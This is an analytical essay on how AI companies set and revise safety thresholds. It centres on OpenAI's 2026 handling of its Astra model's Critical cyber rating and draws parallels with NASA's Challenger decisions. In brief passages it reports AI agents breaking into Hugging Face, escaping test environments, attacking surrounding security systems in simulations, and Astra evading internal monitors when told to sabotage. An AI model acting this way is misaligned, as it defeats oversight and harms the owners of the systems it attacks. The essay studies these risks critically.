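On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and discussions with experts. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

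Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI also said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

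Part of the slowdown was a response to an accident, and might have happened without any framework. OpenAI had already begun restricting its research systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and it later linked the two-week pause to that incident. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's public release. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, with wider access for vetted defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to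 security.

OpenAI's declaration that the threshold had been met stopped nothing, because the large run had already resumed and the safeguards had passed the company's own review. The rule had its effect earlier, on 7 August, when OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the danger. Had it waited for proof, it would have had 25 fewer days to strengthen its security.

### What each version required

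The two versions of the framework would have put somewhat different demands on OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | First version (2023) | Version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical; paused some work on Astra | If it forecast Critical, prepare safeguards that bring the risk down to High | If it forecast Critical, add safeguards during development |
| 18 August | Kept the largest run on hold; promised to revise the framework | Same as on 7 August | Same as on 7 August |
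| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical | Continue only if the risk is High or lower after safeguards | Halt until it has specified Critical-level safeguards; continue only if they sufficiently minimize the risk |
| 3 September | Released Astra with restrictions | Release only if the risk is Medium or lower after safeguards | Release only if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |

Whether OpenAI complied with version 2 depends mainly on what "specified" means. The framework lists detailed security controls for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI could argue that it specified the missing controls when it announced stricter security on 7 August, so it did not need to halt everything. A stricter reader could say that a few paragraphs in an announcement are not a standard, and that OpenAI should have stopped all training of Astra until it had one. The wording allows either reading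 because it does not require OpenAI to publish the standard or have anyone else check it.

Astra might have passed under the first version of the framework, even though that version looks tougher because it required a rating of Medium or lower for release. With the normal safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of a set of tasks requiring a working demonstration of a security flaw, compared with 92% in the version for vetted defenders. Repeating the old tests on the public version could well have produced a rating of Medium or lower. The defenders' version would probably have scored higher, but the first version of the framework accepted restricting a model to trusted users as a possible safeguard.

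OpenAI might also have avoided the Critical label under the first version of the policy. One test in that version was whether a model could break into "all software projects", and nobody showed that Astra could. The 2025 rewrite reduced this to "many hardened real-world critical systems", which made the policy stricter on this point because a less capable model could now count as Critical. The alternative test, a new kind of attack carried out from start to finish, stayed the same.

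Version 2 is harder to apply to the release itself. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve attempts therefore got past the model's own refusals, though other safeguards might still have caught them. The framework gives no number for deciding whether that is enough when the harm in question is thousands of deaths.

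### The published evidence

OpenAI published much more evidence for the Critical rating than the framework required. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI warned that the model might have seen some of the flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, and found two previously unknown flaws.

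The company's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. When the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, they asked for an attack on the official release, and Astra produced one in another 12 hours. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

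Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, and some of its attacks worked on phones, browsers and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI decided that a browser, an operating system and Irregular's less protected targets amounted to "many hardened" systems. A company looking for an excuse to avoid the "Critical" level could have decided otherwise, so this part of the episode counts in OpenAI's favour.

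OpenAI was similarly cautious about biology, rating Astra High as a precaution while noting that laboratory studies with novices might later change this conclusion. In one test, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below OpenAI's warning threshold of 80%. But it had refused to answer many of the others, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. This scoring method puts the burden of proof on the company, because refusing to answer cannot make the model look less capable than it is.

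The rating for self-improvement is more surprising. OpenAI rates a model High if it helps the company's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. OpenAI judged that Astra fell short, partly because it solved 78% of a set of real research bugs, below the company's indicative threshold. Six days after the release, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that AI agents could perform some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. The two statements are compatible, since a model can do some long tasks without being a good assistant, but Astra can't have been far below the threshold.

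Self-improvement counts as Critical only if a model is a superhuman research scientist or makes AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. A roughly twofold acceleration brought Anthropic close to its own threshold, but it would leave OpenAI well short of its Critical level.

### Who made the decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders, reviewed an internal report on Astra's safeguards and made a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he chooses) then decided the safeguards were sufficient. Leadership also appoints the group's members and may act without consulting them. A committee of the board can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. The public has seen only a summary of the internal report because, OpenAI says, some details could help attackers.

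The first version also required a dedicated Preparedness team to run tests and report monthly to the advisory group, leadership and the board. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July, shortly before the Astra decision. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Restraint or a short delay

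Many observers credited OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities. Security Affairs' *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns* called it "a meaningful choice" to use the framework to slow a model instead of only documenting the risk.

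Siddiqui (2026) was less impressed. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* reported in September that Altman had told employees about a possible voluntary pause with rival companies. By then so many people were using Astra that OpenAI had closed its $200 plan to new subscribers to save computing power.

Both reactions are partly justified. OpenAI delayed a valuable product and accepted a large running cost for monitoring. But early readers of the framework expected "Critical" to mean that a model was too dangerous to have around, and in practice it meant that the model needed about four more weeks of work. That work may have been enough. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned that such results do not show that a model will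 be reliable in other settings. It also found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage.

### The missing third version

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical under the April 2025 version. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how it would meet new laws in California and Europe, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

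The promised revision had still not appeared by early December. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be "safety cases", evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current safeguards. OpenAI has therefore changed its practice considerably without publishing new thresholds, so it is hard for outsiders to know what would stop the next Critical model.

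### Thresholds shared between companies

OpenAI has argued that companies should not set such thresholds separately. Lehane acknowledged in September that leading laboratories "largely set their own rules", and called for mandatory national requirements and common standards for when development should slow or stop. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed common measurements and incident reports across countries. In October, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company promised concrete proposals for pacing AI development.

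Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company published a first outline on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that limits are necessary even for a perfectly aligned AI, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.

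The argument for sharing the thresholds is that a company loses ground to its competitors if it holds back alone. Anthropic gave much the same reason for ending its promise to pause. If every leading company had to pass the same check at the same point, none would fall behind the others by taking the time to pass it. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. That is a sensible place to start, given what OpenAI found about Astra.

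To locate the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *p*<sub>*N*</sub>, then

perplexity = (1 / (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>))<sup>1/*N*</sup>

Suppose a text has four words, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

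Companies could compare their models by perplexity without first agreeing on how to test for each danger, and OpenAI has decided to publish how its own scores have changed. But perplexity, like compute, is an indirect measure of danger. Companies would have to use the same text and make sure no model had trained on it. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI paused in August, can also make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A threshold based on perplexity alone could miss such an improvement, so the choice of the other tests matters a great deal.

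OpenAI has not yet proposed a value for the first threshold or explained what a company must show to pass it. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That accurately describes the current text, but it would no longer be accurate if companies agreed on a number and let somebody else check it.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a joint standards body by early 2027. They plan to do so without government oversight, so they could set the thresholds they themselves have to pass.

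## How thresholds are gamed and how they drift

NASA, like the companies building AI, wrote safety rules that its own project had to meet. In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman told the commission that investigated the accident, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it near 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose one. It eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, about one in every 68 flights.

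Managers treated earlier safe flights as evidence of safety, but the 24 before *Challenger*'s last launch were very weak evidence. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights was 0.99<sup>24</sup>, or 79%. NASA had better evidence from earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Officials disregarded this record because those rockets had carried no crew.

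### Getting used to damage

The accident began in a booster rocket joint, where rubber O-rings were supposed to seal in hot gas. On earlier flights the gas had eroded some of the rings, which the designers had not expected and which was a sign that nobody fully understood the joint. On one flight the gas had eaten into a ring to a third of its radius. In an experiment a ring had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through. The bridge still stands but has no safety factor, because its beams were never supposed to crack.

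The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this process the "normalization of deviance". In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that people at NASA had mostly followed the agency's rules. Each time, they accepted a little more damage as within the expected range, and no single decision looked reckless to them.

NASA also changed what counted as a failure. Its original rule for the main engines seems to have been that two samples had to run without failing for twice as long as NASA wanted to use the engine. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's version of this rule, a cracked turbine blade was a failure. When cracks appeared in the shuttle's blades, NASA dropped the factor of two and limited one set of blades to the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. Officials then argued that only a completely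 broken blade was a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

Feynman blamed the launch schedule. Engineers could not meet the original rules fast enough to keep up with it, so officials changed the rules, "often with apparently logical arguments", to certify flights in time.

AI companies have also had warnings. After agents escaped from test environments in 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models. A company could have taken the lack of deaths as reassurance, as NASA did with the eroded O-rings.

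Some policies leave more room for complacency. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows weaker safeguards if data suggest that people seldom try to misuse the models it covers. That makes sense for common crimes such as fraud, but a few years without a catastrophic attack are weak evidence that the risk is low. If such an attack happened once in 50 years on average, there would be a 94% chance of getting through any three years without one. The space shuttle similarly completed 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster.

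### Ten small increases

Companies have a good argument for judging a model by its marginal risk. If a rival's model already helps people plan cyberattacks, withholding an equally capable model protects almost no one, because attackers can use the rival's. The company that holds back also loses customers, perhaps to a competitor that cares less about safety.

The trouble is that each release becomes part of the world against which companies judge the next one. Suppose they accept any model that raises the yearly risk of a catastrophe by no more than 10% of its current level. If the risk starts at *r* and each release raises it by a fraction *g*, then after *n* releases it is

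*r* × (1 + *g*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each release raises the risk by 10%, ten releases multiply it by 1.1<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.6. A yearly risk of 1% becomes 2.6%, although nobody approved an increase of more than a tenth at once. Twenty releases multiply the original risk by about 6.7.

The steps also get bigger. The first release adds 0.1 percentage points and the tenth adds 0.24, though both count as 10%. Measuring the total increase from the original 1% would reveal this growth. If the limit were a 50% total increase, the fifth release would exceed it, because 1.1<sup>5</sup> is 1.61.

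This calculation assumes that every release adds to the danger. Ten equally capable and guarded models may be hardly more dangerous than one, since an attacker needs only one of them. But companies compete to make each model more capable than the last, and a marginal rule gives them a reason to relax safeguards when a rival does. The risk can then rise step by step, even if no one acts in bad faith.

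### Twelve frameworks without a number

A fixed limit on the total risk would stop the ratchet. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues looked for such limits in the published policies of twelve companies. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company from 0 to 100% on each criterion. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored most of the criteria, another first scored those on governance, and two others checked the results.

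All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the most risk they would accept. Meta came first with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Some companies described the harm they wanted to prevent. xAI, for example, specified more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from malicious use. But none gave a probability at which such harm would become unacceptable, and none set a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum share of jailbreaks that may succeed.

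The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 51%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use. Such a company would score 75% on governance but only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies seem to be neglecting known methods of oversight, while good methods for setting limits on AI risk may not exist yet. Ziosi and colleagues also found that frontier AI practices often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it.

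The scores measure what companies promise, so a company that broke all its promises could score well, while one with strict but unpublished limits would score badly. The study gives the governance score of one company, G42, as 38% in one place and 42% in another, so small differences mean little. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study, had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall. The poor scores on risk tolerance still matter, because even if some companies have good private limits, outsiders cannot see whether those limits change.

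Two companies revised their frameworks during the study. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many of its promises and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It also removed specific capability thresholds from its draft. The final version came out in August 2025, a month after xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

### Rewording the trigger at Google and Meta

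The other company, Google DeepMind, included a threshold in its February 2025 framework for AI that substantially accelerated AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. In September it replaced this with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", without giving a figure or a period. Suppose progress ran at 1 unit a year until 2024, then at 1.5 units in 2025 and 2.2 in 2026. The 2026 rate would cross the first threshold because it is more than double the 2020–2024 rate. But it is only about 1.5 times the 2025 rate, which could also count as historical by then.

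Google DeepMind also removed the quantitative benchmarks from its cyber thresholds and stopped naming the three internal councils that oversaw the framework. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that most needed strict governance. Concentrating on the worst threats is sensible, but it does not require vaguer thresholds.

The next version, in April 2026, made the framework stricter in some ways, adding lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches one of these levels when it can understand its situation and evade oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control. The new version did not restore the figure of twice the 2020–2024 rate. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter *Frontier Risk*, judged the update an improvement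 but found its new section on governance thin.

For misuse, Google's current framework compares a model with a world without generative AI, so the company cannot avoid a threshold by pointing to a rival's model. But once a model has crossed the threshold, Google may consider rivals' models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If other public models have similar capabilities and poor protections, it considers the added risk "likely low". It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if this matches the security of comparable models, so rivals' lower standards can still lower Google's.

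Meta moved its main trigger in the opposite direction. Its earlier thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a second model with the same dangerous ability could escape them. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, requires only that a model would "substantially contribute" to the scenario. Meta also asks whether people could cause the same harm without general-purpose AI, so competitors' models don't lower the standard. The phrase "uniquely enable" remains in one of the two definitions of "Critical", the highest level.

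Meta's new framework is less clear about what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Stelling and colleagues had found that Meta clearly promised in the earlier framework to stop development if safeguards failed. A table in the new one allows development of a Critical model to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The text below the table is stricter and requires safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta's Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk, who assign a model's risk level, would presumably decide which standard applies.

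Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). On safety frameworks, they gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. The institute reported that all four had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, some by making them depend on competitors. The panel called this a "moving goalpost". A single grade can mislead because a company can tighten one part of its framework while loosening another. Meta, for example, made its trigger stricter but weakened what follows from it.

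### Room to choose the test

A company can leave a threshold unchanged and still make it harder to reach by changing the test. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that are supposed to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. If a model sets off an alert but the company judges that it is still far from the real threshold, the response may include "updating the alert threshold". This is reasonable if the alert was too sensitive, but it relies on the company's own judgement that the model is still far from dangerous.

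Meta does not apply a fixed set of tests to every model. This is reasonable, because old tests become too easy and new abilities need new ones. But when two models take different tests, a reader cannot tell whether the later one was safer or took easier tests. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta had not disclosed what test score would count as dangerous for chemical and biological weapons.

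The law does little to narrow the choice of how to model risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that the EU's Code of Practice requires "state of the art" risk modelling, although experts have not agreed on what that is. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the chance of each, but nobody can make such a list for an AI model that people use for almost anything. Two competent teams could therefore reach very different risk estimates for the same AI model, and a company could comply with the Code while using the lower one. Test results are even weaker evidence when a model can recognise that it is being tested, because it may behave differently after release.

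Companies also have to decide when to test again, and as with the colliders, a risk can be split into parts that are each judged separately. Suppose a company repeats its full safety tests only when its model improves by at least 10 points on a benchmark, and each monthly update adds 3 points. The company will never repeat the tests if it compares each update with the one before, but if it compares each update with the last fully tested version, it will repeat them at the fourth update, when the total gain reaches 12 points.

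Google DeepMind uses the second method, which is the right one. Similarly, one of Meta's triggers for a new safety report compares a model's computing power with that of the last version that had a report. Both companies still decide for themselves which improvements are "material". Google DeepMind also requires a new assessment only if it believes the improvement could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable, but the assessment is partly meant to determine that.

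### Telling learning from drift

Some revisions are improvements. The first AI thresholds were guesses, and keeping a guess after learning that it was wrong would be foolish. The FDA made its cancer limit a hundred times more lenient in the 1970s and gave defensible reasons.

The FAA was considering a change for turbine blades similar to the one NASA made. A cracked blade can run for some time before it breaks, and the FAA thought it might take that time into account, but only for thoroughly tested materials, with established models and within the range of past experience. The shuttle's engine met none of these conditions. Feynman allowed that NASA might be right that cracks grew slowly enough to be safe, but he objected that NASA had relied on this without knowing it was true.

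Outsiders seldom know enough to judge a change on its technical merits. They can still ask whether the company made it before or after a model came near the threshold, who approved it, and whether the company published a reason. The table applies these questions to four changes.

| Change | Timing | Who approved it | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI drops its draft thresholds, August 2025 | After Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks | Not stated | No clear reason |
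| Google DeepMind drops the figure for faster AI progress, September 2025 | No known crossing beforehand | Unnamed internal bodies | A general one, about "sharpened" definitions |
| Anthropic replaces its threshold for entry-level research, February 2026 | Two weeks after saying that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out | Its board, after consulting its trust | Yes, at length |
| Meta broadens its main trigger, April 2026 | Published with its new model, Muse Spark | Its own executives | Yes, as part of a "more rigorous" framework |

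xAI's change looks worst. Anthropic's had suspicious timing but a full public explanation, which lets critics argue with the reasons instead of guessing at them. Meta's timing was just as close. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the new framework on 8 April, the day the company unveiled Muse Spark. But timing is much less suspicious when a change makes a threshold easier to cross, as this one did.

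The answers to these questions can raise or lower suspicion, but they can't prove whether a company gamed its threshold. A company may discover a flaw in its threshold because a model has come close enough to test it. A company that plans ahead can also loosen a rule long before any model approaches it and publish a convincing reason for the change.

### Slowing the drift

Google DeepMind and Meta both promise to review their frameworks at least once a year, but that promise does not prevent them from changing a threshold at any other time, including the week a model approaches it. A stricter rule would let a company tighten a threshold at any time but apply a looser one only to models it had not begun to train. If xAI's draft had been in force under such a rule, its cyber thresholds would still have applied to Grok 4. But a company that had set a threshold too strictly by mistake would have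 to keep it for another model, perhaps for several months.

Public changelogs take less work. California already requires large developers to explain material changes to their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues think these explanations would help outsiders distinguish learning from weakened commitments. But a log that covers only changes in wording will miss a new test or baseline. Google DeepMind's rule on alert thresholds, for instance, does not require the company to announce when it moves one. A company could make such changes visible by reporting results for at least one model under both the old and new rules. If the model fails the old test and passes the new one, readers will know how much the change mattered.

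Outside approval is stronger if the company cannot proceed without it. NASA could abandon the FAA's rule on cracked blades because the FAA had no authority over the shuttle. An AI company could not abandon a threshold this way if a regulator had the power to refuse the change. The regulator would also need staff who understood the tests and could see the company's data, or it would end up approving whatever explanation the company offered. Even then, governments can come under pressure to relax a rule, as the EU has in the campaign to raise its compute threshold.

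The most thorough remedy is to have limits set by people who do not profit from the models. This directly addresses one motive for drift, but there are others. NASA had no shareholders, yet Feynman suspected that its managers exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, unless they sincerely believed their own figures. Whoever sets the limit should therefore also be independent of the project's budget and schedule.

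The shuttle programme came close to this with its flight software. A separate group checked the software the way a customer looking for faults would, and treated every error it found as very serious. Such errors had turned up only about six times. Feynman had seen standards slip for the boosters and the engines, but he found no sign of that in the software checks. Managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests, arguing that they were expensive and no longer necessary so late in the shuttle's history.
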